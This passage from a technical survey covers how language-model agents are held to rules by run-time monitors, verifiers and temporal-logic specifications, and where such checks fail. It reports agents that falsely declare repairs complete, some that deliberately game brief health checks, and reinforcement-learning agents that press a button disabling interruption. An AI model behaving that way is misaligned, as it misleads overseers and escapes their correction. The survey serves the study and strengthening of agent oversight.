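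In the first setting, the program blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for two that had already scored well. In the second setting, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models did worst in this setting, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced endings. It could evidently correct many of its mistakes when given the chance.

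Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping partway through a procedure can do harm. If the agent has already switched users to the new server but hasn't finished copying the data, ending the run could be worse than allowing the call that broke the rule. An administrator could avoid this by deciding beforehand how to return the system to a safe state from each stage of the migration.

The same compliance score can be used in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a reward that was half compliance, a quarter correct answers and a quarter similarity to a reference run. On 39 tasks with procedures it hadn't seen in training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance part of the reward, but it does show that training can reduce how often a monitor has to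 block an agent, which monitoring alone can't do.

### Rules that a critic learns from past runs

In the work described so far, people or a model write the rules before the agent starts. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses a second language model to read finished runs and propose new rules. Each rule has the form G(situation → X action), which means that whenever the situation holds, the agent must or must not take the action next. One rule from the Minecraft experiments says that an agent with a wooden pickaxe must not craft another. The software then rejects any action that breaks a rule and prompts the agent to choose again.

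With GPT-4.1 as the agent and o3-mini as the critic, the number of household tasks completed rose from 47 to 72 out of 100. The critic studied failed attempts at these same tasks for up to two rounds, so the gain shows that an agent can do better on a second or third attempt, but not that the rules carry over to new tasks. In Minecraft, the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, but the test covered only five runs.

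These rules are meant to improve efficiency as well as safety, and some are bound to be wrong. Gokhale and colleagues therefore remove a rule if it repeatedly blocks the agent. That is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, but dangerous for one that protects the only copy of a database, because an agent that kept trying to delete the database would eventually be allowed to. An administrator would want to exempt the safety rules from removal.

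The critic's ability to find missing requirements may be more useful for checking decompositions. If the cleanup job emptied the temporary folder during a practice run, the critic could propose a rule against copying data there. But it can only express this rule if there is a proposition for the folder. Gokhale and colleagues found that inadequate propositions were the most common cause of failure in the household tasks.

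### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from run-time blocking. The experiments ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks. Each agent worked alone, with a planner and a general verifier, and with a planner and a verifier that also had the policy rules. Three repetitions of every combination gave 2,970 runs.

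The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. When it rejected a call, it returned a reason and the agent tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the software carried out the last proposed call anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

For GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the non-compliant calls the agent proposed. An audit script then checked the finished runs for violations. A task counted as a safe success only if the agent completed it without a violation.

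| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The highest rate of safe success in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with the general verifier. Verification also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" in the title.

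Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and overall success hardly changed with one, so blocking can't have ruined many tasks that would otherwise have gone well. However, the verifier failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones. Sah and colleagues report that the agents failed to find a compliant alternative after nearly 85% of interventions.

The 94.1% figure also needs careful interpretation. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's retail successes still contained a violation, about the same share as before. Since the software rarely forced a rejected call through, the verifier must have approved most of the calls that the audit later counted as violations. A high blocking rate can therefore coexist with a high violation rate because the two are measured differently.

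Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but note that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication. Both models are also far weaker than current ones. More broadly, Dantas and colleagues conclude that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

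### Why Agent-C did better

Agent-C and the verifier-tax study used the same ordinary tasks, so the tasks don't explain the difference. The models explain some of it, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are much stronger than the two models Sah and colleagues tested. But Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of the models they tested, and with Agent-C it completed 42.1% of the retail tasks within the rules.

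How each system responds to a bad call explains less than it first seems to. Agent-C produces a compliant call, while the verifier only refuses the call and explains why. But when Kamath and colleagues turned off Agent-C's fine-grained control and just prompted Qwen3-8B again after each rejection, the model still completed 36.5% of the retail tasks.

The quality of the check probably matters more. Agent-C tests each call with a solver that has the full trace and can look up stored data, whereas the verifier in the verifier-tax study was a small language model reading text. The SOPBench comparison supports this explanation because, with the same agent and tasks, the contracts did far better than a language model judging each call. However, that judge blocked too many legitimate calls, whereas the verifier let too many violations through.

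The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to enforcement. In τ-bench a language model plays the customer, and the agent often needs information from the customer to follow the rules. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, while Sah and colleagues used the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. The studies also defined violations differently. Kamath and colleagues measured compliance with the rules that Agent-C enforces, and by that standard even the unguarded Qwen3-8B had 11.3% safe success in retail, compared with 0.0% and 2.6% for the unguarded agents in the other study. Running Agent-C's solver and Sah and colleagues' verifier on the same agent, with the same simulated customer and the same audit, would show how much of the gap comes from the check itself.

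## What temporal logic and reward machines cannot express

Even when every label is correct, a migration can satisfy every formula in its specification and still do something the administrator would have forbidden. This can happen for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

- Nobody wrote the requirement. The administrator never considered whether outsiders could read the new copy. Another formula fixes this.
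- The labels have no proposition for it. The administrator wrote "outsiders can never read the new copy", but the labelling function never looks at file permissions. More labelling code fixes this.
- No formula in the language expresses it, whatever the propositions. The administrator wants the agent's public status messages not to depend on what is in the customers' records. This takes a different language, which usually costs more to check.

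The limits of the formal language are probably the least common cause of missed violations, since almost all the violations that Xiao and colleagues' contracts missed came from unwritten requirements. But these limits are easy to overlook, because a language model that tries to translate a requirement that the formal language cannot express will probably write a similar formula with a different meaning.

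### Every second step

Suppose the agent must stop an application from writing to a database while the agent copies the data, and the only command for this is a toggle that alternately pauses and resumes the application. The application must be running at the end, so the agent must call the toggle an even number of times. Let *t* be true at each step where the agent calls it. No LTL formula over *t* can check that the number of calls is even, but an automaton can do so with two states, *even* and *odd*, by switching between them whenever *t* is true.

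The reason is that LTL is exactly as expressive as the first-order logic of order. This theorem goes back to Hans Kamp in 1968, and *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) states it in this form. First-order formulas can quantify over single steps, specify which of two steps is earlier, and state what is true at each. For example, φ U ψ becomes "there is a step at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every earlier step". The logic cannot quantify over *sets* of steps, such as the set of every second call.

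*Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the same class of properties as counter-free. Roughly, every LTL formula has a number N such that, once a stretch of the trace has occurred N times in a row, one more repetition never changes the verdict. The toggle requirement has no such N, because one more call always changes the verdict, as when an acceptable run of 1,000 calls becomes unacceptable at 1,001.

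The standard example in the literature of a property that temporal logic cannot express is "*p* holds at every even step", with no condition on the odd steps. If *p* holds for a long stretch and then fails once, the verdict depends on whether the length of the stretch was even or odd, and no single formula can track this for stretches of every length. A formula that makes *p* alternate between true and false is too strict, because it also forbids *p* at the odd steps.

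The easiest way to fix the toggle is with a better label. If the labelling function reports *w*, "the application is running", then F(end ∧ w) is enough. Some richer logics let the formula introduce an extra proposition itself. Quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL) can express "there is a way to mark steps with *q* such that *q* starts true, alternates from then on, and *p* holds wherever *q* does". QPTL captures every regular property, meaning every property a finite automaton can check. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) uses linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) for monitors. LDLf combines LTLf with regular expressions and captures every regular property of finite traces.

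The extra expressive power needn't make checking harder. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) reports that deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, so it takes polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. With a limit on the length of the trace, the problem is NP-complete. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2021) put automata inside the formulas, which covers all regular properties, and proved that satisfiability is still in PSPACE. As they note, the added expressiveness doesn't raise the computational complexity. But somebody also has to approve the formula, and people already misread "until" in ordinary LTL.

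### Counting without a limit

A fixed limit is no problem for LTL. If *r* is true at each transfer, "at most two transfers" is

¬F(r ∧ X F(r ∧ X F r))

A formula can require that *r* hold at no more than two steps. Its automaton has four states, which track whether *r* has held at zero, one, two or more than two steps. A limit of 1,000 would take 1,002 states, so it is more practical to keep the count outside the formula, as ContrAgent does.

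No finite automaton can check a requirement such as "as many returns as loans" when the number of loans has no limit. The same is true of a requirement that a database agent delete as many temporary snapshots as it creates, if it may create any number. Suppose an automaton with m states could check the loans. There are m + 1 possible runs of 0 to m loans, so two runs with different numbers of loans, i and j, must lead to the same state. If i returns follow each run, the automaton gives both the same verdict, but only the run with i loans is balanced.

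Reward machines cannot express the requirement that a and b be true equally often, because they have finitely many states and the imbalance between the two counts can grow without limit. LTL cannot express it either, since LTLf formulas compile to finite automata. If runs have a maximum length, an automaton with one state for each possible imbalance can check the requirement, but the number of states grows with that length. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) describes an extension of temporal logic in which the requirement is #a − #b = 0, where # counts how often something has been true.

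Some requirements depend on order as well as number. If a migration fails partway, the agent may have to undo its changes in reverse order. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks by giving the reward machine a stack, a list that it can read and change only at the top. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine adds each direction to the stack on the way in. On the way out, each move must be the opposite of the direction on top, which the machine then removes.

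The drawback is that the agent's policy may depend on everything in the stack. If each step can add one of four directions, a 20-step episode allows about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that depend only on the top few symbols. In the maze, the top symbol is enough because the next move depends on nothing else in the stack. This leaves five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Counting needs only one kind of symbol, so the number of possible stacks grows linearly with the length of the episode.

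*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters instead of a stack. Varricchione and colleagues point out that a machine with two or more counters is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard model of what any computer can do. No program can run the refinement test on all such machines, because no program can decide in general whether one accepts any trace at all. With stacks, a program can still run the test if only one of the formulas needs a stack, but the test is undecidable in general if both the goal and a subgoal need one.

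### Ranking policies

A monitor only has to accept or reject a run, but a training objective also has to rank policies, including flawed ones, because a learner improves by moving from a worse policy to a better one and may never reach the best.

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms for stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determine this for all 289 ordered pairs and find that reward machines and LTL can each produce rankings that the other can't.

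Reward machines can express some preferences that LTL cannot, because they assign numerical rewards. Suppose three migration plans all work, with no downtime, ten minutes of downtime and an hour of downtime, and the administrator prefers them in that order. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so if outcomes are deterministic, every plan scores 1 or 0 and no formula can put all three in strict order. Adding "less than 15 minutes of downtime" would only separate the third plan from the other two. A reward machine can give the plans rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The paper's example is simpler, with a single state and three actions that all lead back to it. In a random environment, LTL can rank more than two policies by their probability of satisfying the formula.

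LTL's advantage appears on infinite runs. In the paper's example, an agent either stays in a safe state or moves to a state it can never leave. A database version would be an agent that looks after a copy indefinitely and has a fixed probability of deleting it at each step. The table compares the formula G o with a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the copy in place, using a discount factor of 0.99.

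| Chance of deletion at each step | Probability of G o | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 99.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 50.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any chance above zero of deleting the copy makes deletion certain in the long run, so the formula ranks the agent that never deletes it above all the others, which it ranks equally. No reward machine with discounting can produce this ranking. Discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, so a tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in the expected reward, whatever rewards the machine assigns. So if all the agents that might delete the copy had the same value, the agent that never does would have that value too.

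Neither column is obviously right. Under the formula, an agent that would probably keep the copy for hundreds of thousands of steps scores no better than one that deletes it at once, while under the reward it scores almost the same as a perfect agent. This difference disappears if the migration has a fixed maximum length. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of deletion at each step satisfies G o with probability 0.999, and this probability also changes smoothly with the chance of deletion.

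Subramani and colleagues compared only policies that choose actions from the current state, but they note that their negative results also hold for policies that use the history. They didn't assess how hard each formalism is to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

### Whether reward machines are weaker than LTL

Many researchers describe reward machines as weaker than LTL. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls them strictly weaker because they are equivalent to regular expressions and so can express only what happens within a finite time. LTL can also require that backups keep happening forever.

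This is compatible with Subramani and colleagues' result because Shao compares languages by which runs they can pick out, whereas Subramani and colleagues compare them by how they can rank policies. A reward machine that can't recognise "backups forever" can still rank three plans by their downtime.

Calling reward machines "strictly weaker" than temporal logic is an overstatement, even if we compare only which runs each can pick out. On finite traces, reward machines are more expressive than LTLf. A reward machine's automaton can check any regular property, such as whether the number of toggle calls is even, while LTLf can check only the regular properties that first-order logic can express. On infinite traces, each can express something the other can't. LTL can require that backups happen infinitely often, and a reward machine can check whether the number of toggle calls was even when *end*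 first became true.

The problem with infinite runs also comes partly from discounting. Shao cites a 2024 result that LTL objectives can be translated into long-run average reward if a finite-memory reward machine supplies the reward. But a long-run average ignores any finite beginning. In an example from Subramani and colleagues, two policies take different routes to the same final state and then stay there. Without a machine to record the route, both have the same average reward, even if one route passed through a disaster.

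### Degrees of success

Losing one customer record and losing the whole database both make G(o ∨ n) false. This is harmless in a monitor that blocks any loss, but an agent in training gets no extra reward for losing less.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version of LTLf in which propositions and formulas take values from 0 to 1. The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. G φ takes the lowest value of φ over the remaining steps, and F φ takes the highest.

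Now let *o* and *n* be the fraction of records that are intact on each server. G(o ∨ n) is 0.98 if the agent copies 98% of the records correctly and then deletes the original, and 0 if it deletes everything. The formula is unchanged, but the labelling function has to measure how much is intact, which is harder than returning true or false.

Taking the higher or lower of two values can also mislead. If the agent moves the records in two batches, each server has half of them midway through the move, so *o* ∨ *n* is 0.5 even though no records are missing. When the lower value is used, an agent gets no credit for improving one requirement while another is still worse.

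These values take little computation. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor stores the highest and lowest values so far in registers, and they report that the number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the size of the formula. They trained agents in 12 environments with true-or-false monitors, with quantitative monitors and with each environment's own hand-written reward. They scored the agents by a measure of task completion that was not used in training.

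| Environment | True or false | Quantitative | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 4.8% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Pendulum | 45.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Taxi | 46.5% | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| Frozen Lake | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| Conveyor Belt (avoid side effects) | 27.1% | 28.7% | 61.0% |

The quantitative monitor scored higher than the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, with Frozen Lake the exception. Most of the gains were a few percentage points, and the largest came in control tasks, where the agent's position and speed are good indicators of how close it is to success. The hand-written reward still scored higher than the quantitative monitor in nine environments.

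### Trade-offs and risk

A conjunction of requirements rejects any plan that breaks one of them, however slightly and however well the plan does on the rest, so it cannot express trade-offs. A reward machine has the opposite problem. Because it adds up rewards, it always lets gains on one requirement offset losses on another. If losing data carries a penalty of 10, for example, a large enough gain in speed can justify some extra risk to the data.

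An administrator might instead want the safest plan, with speed used only to break ties. This is a lexicographic preference, named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Subramani and colleagues show that some lexicographic rankings can't come from any objective that gives each policy a single number. A formalism that keeps several rewards separate and ranks their combinations directly can express these rankings, but they suspect it is intractable to optimise in general.

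Most administrators would probably accept a small risk and then care about speed. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can state the limit on risk:

P≤0.0001 [F lost]

This means the probability of ever losing the data is at most one in 10,000. Shao argues that such limits are less useful in reinforcement learning, since the natural aim is to make success as likely as possible. That is reasonable when no other goal conflicts with success, but here speed also matters, and an agent that maximised the probability of success would keep repeating slow checks for smaller and smaller gains.

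Scoring each run and maximising the average can't express a limit of this kind either. Subramani and colleagues consider an objective that requires an outcome to have at least a 50% probability, with no preference among higher probabilities. A score that favours the outcome must be higher for runs that produce it, so a 90% probability gives a higher average than a 60% probability, even though the objective treats them as equally good.

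To check a PCTL formula in advance, a program needs a model with a probability for every uncertain event, such as how often copying fails, and somebody has to measure or guess these probabilities. Testing is slow when the limit is strict. It takes about 30,000 migrations in a row without a loss to be 95% confident that the true loss rate is at most one in 10,000. The outcome of a single migration can't prove whether the rate is within the limit.

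### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements that don't involve probabilities also can't be judged from one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that schedules a team meeting. The user allows it to reveal whether each slot in the calendar is free, but not why a slot is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so each offer is fine by itself. Together, the two runs show that the offer depends on the confidential reason.

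A requirement on single runs is a trace property, which is a set T of acceptable traces. A system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in T. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *systems*, each represented by the set of traces it can produce. The calendar requirement is a hyperproperty because any two runs with the same request and the same free and busy slots must offer the same slots.

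Pandey and colleagues prove in three steps that a monitor that checks only single runs and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this requirement.

1. Take any run, and imagine an assistant that can produce only that run. It never makes different offers for the same free and busy slots, so it meets the requirement.
2. If the monitor flagged this run, it would raise a false alarm about that assistant. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore let the run pass.
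3. This holds for every run, so the monitor never flags anything, including the runs of an assistant that does leak the reason.

The proof holds however the monitor reaches its verdict and whatever it can see within the run. So a more capable language model wouldn't help, and neither would a label that gives the confidential reason. An extra label was enough in the toggle example because the missing fact was about the run being monitored.

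A migration agent could leak information in the same way. Suppose it reads customers' records to check them and then publishes a maintenance schedule. If it gives a customer a different time because that customer's records mention a lawsuit, the schedule reveals something about the records, even though each possible schedule looks ordinary on its own.

One way around the theorem is to impose a stricter rule than the goal requires. If the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot, its offers depend only on which slots are free, so it can't leak the reason. A monitor can check this rule on each run, but it will also reject an assistant that always offers the latest free slot, which is equally harmless. The theorem implies that any monitor of single runs that catches leaks must reject some harmless behaviour. A good decomposition might still include such a rule as a subgoal, because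 a monitor can check it on single runs, which is impossible for the original goal.

HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can state the original requirement by naming two runs, π and π′. In the following formula, *request*, *busy* and *offer* stand for everything the run contains about each:

∀π ∀π′: G(request and busy agree in π and π′) → G(offer agrees in π and π′)

The refinement test still works for this goal. The solver searches for a set of runs that all satisfy the subgoals, including two that together violate the goal. The formula for this search puts "there exist two runs" before "for all runs", and Chalupa and colleagues prove that satisfiability is decidable for formulas with this pattern.

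The formula is too strict for an assistant that sometimes chooses among free slots at random, because its offers can differ between runs even if it ignores the reason. A better requirement is that for any two runs there exists a third with the reason from one and the offer from the other, so any offer the assistant can make for one reason is also possible for every other reason. Chalupa and colleagues give a formula of this form for keeping a secret input independent of a public output. The formula puts "for all" before "there exists", and satisfiability for that pattern is undecidable in general. This requirement still doesn't rule out an assistant that is more likely to offer slot 11 when the reason is an interview. Ruling that out requires probabilities as well as comparisons between runs.

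Other hyperproperties concern what people can learn from a system. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, require a hiring system to let every rejected applicant know of some change to the application that would have led to an offer. They describe two versions of the system that produce the same runs, but only one lets applicants see afterwards what the recruiter wanted and so work out what they should have changed. Labels that record only the applications, the recruiter's preferences and the offers are identical in both versions, so a check also needs information about what each person can observe.

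Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking for their logic is decidable on systems with finitely many states, but it requires a model of the system, and nobody has such a model of how a language model chooses a meeting slot or a maintenance time. An administrator can still test for a leak by running the agent on two copies of the database that differ in one confidential record and comparing the schedules. If the agent's choices are partly random, the administrator has to run it many times on each copy and compare how often each schedule appears.

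## When every subgoal is met and the goal is not

Ordinary LTL can rule out most staged loopholes, though some violations show up only when someone compares several runs. Usually one formula accepts the bad run and a slightly stricter one rejects it. The stricter formula the administrator needs depends on what went wrong. A result may not last, two conditions may hold at different times, or the condition that triggers a duty may never occur. An early choice can also block a later stage, and an agent can do damage that no subgoal mentions.

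### Results that don't last

The subgoal F n holds on the trace {o}, {o, n}, {o}, in which the agent makes the new copy and a cleanup job then deletes it. The stricter formula F G n, "from some step on, the new server always has an intact copy", is false on this trace. On finite traces, F G n is equivalent to F(end ∧ n), which means that n holds at the last step, so the formula is false because of the deletion only if the trace includes the deletion.

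*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 20 repair tasks in realistic business software, with 3,000 attempts in total. An agent had an hour to find the problem, fix it and declare the work done. A program then kept sending traffic to the service for three minutes and measured whether the service ran normally. It also restarted the affected part or triggered the problem again to check whether the fix was still in place. The best configuration passed about 64% of the time.

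In 782 of the roughly 1,900 failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. In 756, the service was still outside its normal range when the agent declared success. (Some failures belong to both groups.)

Let *h* mean "the service is running normally", and suppose the trace ends when the agent declares success. F h accepts a run in which the service recovered only for a moment. F(end ∧ h) rejects any run in which the service isn't running normally when the agent declares success. The trace has to continue past a restart to reveal a fix that the restart undoes. With *s* for "the service restarts", the formula for this is F(s ∧ F(end ∧ h)). G(s → F h), "the service runs normally at some point after every restart", is true of any trace without a restart. Fu and colleagues' program avoids that problem by doing the restart itself.

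A side experiment separates F h from F G h almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues changed one task so that an outside process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported resolving the fault because a test write had succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. The health checks rejected all 11 reports.

These 11 agents were overconfident, but an agent could also choose a temporary recovery because it expects the check to be brief. Fu and colleagues list this as an example of deliberately gaming the checks, but they don't report how often it happened. Four language models judged the attempts for signs of gaming. Of the runs that all four scored, the judges put between 0.0% and 3.2% in the most serious category, which also covers other kinds of gaming. A temporal formula would reject a run with only a temporary recovery, whatever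 the agent intended.

Agents also undid their own repairs. In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these attempts passed. In 329 of the failed attempts, the agent broke a safety check, most often by moving a maintenance window from one unsafe time to another. The formula F G h expresses the requirement they missed, that h eventually becomes true and stays true. But a monitor that blocked harmful changes after a successful repair would have been more useful than checking the formula at the end.

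### Conditions met at different times

The Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, is a puzzle that some planning programs of the early 1970s could not solve. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

An obvious decomposition has two subgoals, *a* ("A is on B") and *b* ("B is on C"). Suppose the planner achieves *a* in as few steps as possible and then does the same for *b*.

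| Move | True afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | {} |
| C to the table | {} |
| A onto B | {a} |
| A back to the table, to free B | {} |
| B onto C | {b} |

The run satisfies F a ∧ F b but not F(a ∧ b). Starting with *b* doesn't help, because the planner puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to remove both to reach A. The shortest solution alternates between the two subgoals. The planner moves C to the table as a step toward *a*, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

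A planner that noticed the missing condition could also continue by moving A onto B, which would finish the tower in five moves instead of three. This recovery is possible because the planner can reverse every block move, whereas an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database can't try the subgoals again.

Requiring both conditions at the last step would close this loophole too, but sometimes people want two conditions to hold together only for a while. To get a consistent copy of a database, the agent has to stop the application from writing during the copy. Let *q* mean that writing is paused and *y* that copying is under way. The trace {o}, {o, q}, {o}, {o, y} satisfies F q ∧ F y, although the agent let the application resume writing before copying began. F(q ∧ y) rejects this trace but would allow the application to resume writing halfway through the copy. The administrator needs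 F y ∧ G(y → q), which requires that copying happen and that writing be paused throughout.

Language models have had similar trouble with whole plans. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which models had to plan multi-day trips under many constraints. Only 0.6% of GPT-4's plans met all the constraints, even though it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and the best combination of such models with external verifiers reached about 65%. Current models would very likely do much better than GPT-4.

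Much of this gap has little to do with time. For example, a plan could choose a reasonable hotel and a reasonable flight that together exceed the budget. A formula such as F(end ∧ within_budget) would catch this, but only because the labelling function had added up the prices. Albayaydh and colleagues also mention that agents lose track of constraints they had already satisfied, and temporal logic is more relevant to this cause.

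Incident-Arena provides more recent evidence that an agent can complete part of a task without achieving the goal. Twelve of its tasks contained more than one fault. In 595 attempts at these tasks, the agent carried out only part of the reference solution, yet it declared 549 of them complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. If *r₁* and *r₂* stand for two repairs, the formula F(end ∧ r₁ ∧ r₂) would reject most of the failed attempts, but whoever wrote it would need to know beforehand that there were two faults.

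### Duties that never come up

Suppose a decomposition includes the rule "if a check fails, copy the data again", or G(f → F r), where *f* means that a check has just failed and *r* that the agent is copying again. An agent makes a damaged copy, doesn't check it, and deletes the original. The trace is {o}, {o, y}, {}. The rule holds only because no check failed, which is called vacuous satisfaction. The run violates the formula *o* U *c*, "keep the old copy until a check succeeds".

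Bacchiani looked for vacuous satisfaction in agents trained with reinforcement learning. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. One optional square makes *act* true, and an agent that enters it must later visit a square that makes *reset* true:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The audit checks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. Replacing *reset* with "false" turns the last clause into G(act → F false). F false is never true, so the clause now means G ¬act, "never enter the optional square". Two eight-move paths show the difference.

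| Path | Trace, without the empty steps | Original formula | With *reset* impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the optional square | {act}, {reset}, {goal} | satisfied | violated |
| Around it | {goal} | satisfied | satisfied |

On the path around the square, the reset clause had no effect. The two paths would score the same in an evaluation that measured only success and reward.

Bacchiani scores a trained policy by the share of its successful runs in which the clause did nothing. A score of 1 means the policy never exercises the clause. Bacchiani also computes the lowest score any comparably successful policy could achieve, to find out whether the environment forces the clause to be idle. In FrozenLake this minimum is zero, so a comparably successful policy could exercise the clause in every successful run.

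Each agent trained with one of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a reward for satisfying the formula, or the same formula reward with potential-based shaping. There were 50 runs per reward. Compared with equally successful policies, agents with the plain formula reward scored 0.237 higher on average, meaning they left the clause idle more often. Agents with shaping scored 0.165 lower, and agents with the ordinary task reward showed no clear difference. The two formula rewards have the same optimal policies, so the form of the reward affected which of those policies the learner found.

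Avoiding the optional square isn't necessarily a fault. If *act* meant opening a dangerous valve and *reset* meant closing it, an administrator might be glad that the agent never opened it. But the successful runs would provide no evidence that the agent would close the valve if it did open it.

### Six explanations for a satisfied or failed clause

Bacchiani sorts the results into six regimes, which satisfaction rates and rewards alone can't tell apart.

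| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | equally successful policies exercise the clause to different degrees, depending on the reward | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | the clause has the same role under every reward | Taxi, where every agent avoided the situation that calls for a maintenance visit |
| Attenuation | the clause's role varies, but not with the reward | OfficeWorld, where agents differed in whether they collected coffee or mail first |
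| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | the task reward and the formula favour different policies | Safe Interruptibility, where 47 of 50 agents with the task reward pressed a button that disables interruption |
| Learnability or stability split | some rewards don't reliably produce a policy that satisfies the formula | a 9×9 grid, where shaping worked in 28 of 28 runs and the other two rewards in none |
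| Specification-ablation hazard | weakening the clause isn't a valid test of its influence | most parts of published specifications |

In the first three regimes the agents succeed, so we can ask what the clause contributed. In a trade-off or a learnability split, at least one reward fails to produce satisfactory behaviour, so it is too early to ask whether the clause was idle. For example, on the 9×9 grid, agents with the plain formula reward still failed after two million training episodes, and someone who saw only their results might have concluded that the specification was impossible.

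The invariance label calls for some caution because Bacchiani assigns it either when the environment forces the clause's role or when all the learned policies happen to agree. In Taxi, each reward had only five runs, so their agreement doesn't prove that no successful agent could enter the maintenance situation. FrozenLake was also the only clear case of matched excess, and all the environments were small enough for exact calculation.

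### Why weakening a clause can mislead

A natural way to find out whether a clause influenced training is to weaken it, train a new agent and compare the two. In FrozenLake, replacing *reset* with "true" makes the last clause trivial and leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can mislead:

1. Every trace that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one.
2. Suppose some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1. It then satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1 as well.
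3. An agent rewarded for satisfying a formula can't do better than probability 1, so this policy is optimal for both formulas.

Both eight-move paths are optimal under both formulas. If one agent goes through the optional square and the other goes around it, the difference may come only from how each learner broke the tie. Taking the same path doesn't prove that the clause had no influence.

A better experiment can measure a formula's influence. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a formula that required visiting the optional square and 50 with one that forbade it. No policy can satisfy both formulas, so the theorem doesn't apply. Every agent learned the objective it was trained on, and the two groups visited clearly different squares.

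To see how common the problem is, Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications, made up of 149 LTL formulas from DeepLTL and 24 reward machine tasks. A program tested whether weakening each of 4,526 occurrences of their parts would give a usable comparison. Only 631, about 14%, passed. The program flagged 3,482 for collisions, where weakening one part gives the same formula as weakening another. The reset clause has this problem because replacing *act* with "false" makes it trivial, and so does replacing *reset* with "true". The program also flagged 1,297 occurrences that the whole formula can't do without, like *goal* in F goal.

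The 14% figure means that a researcher who picked a clause at random and weakened it usually wouldn't be able to isolate that clause's effect. It doesn't show that the other 86% of clauses have no effect, because nobody trained agents on these specifications for the audit. The theorem could apply even to the 631 clauses that passed.

### Choices that block a later stage

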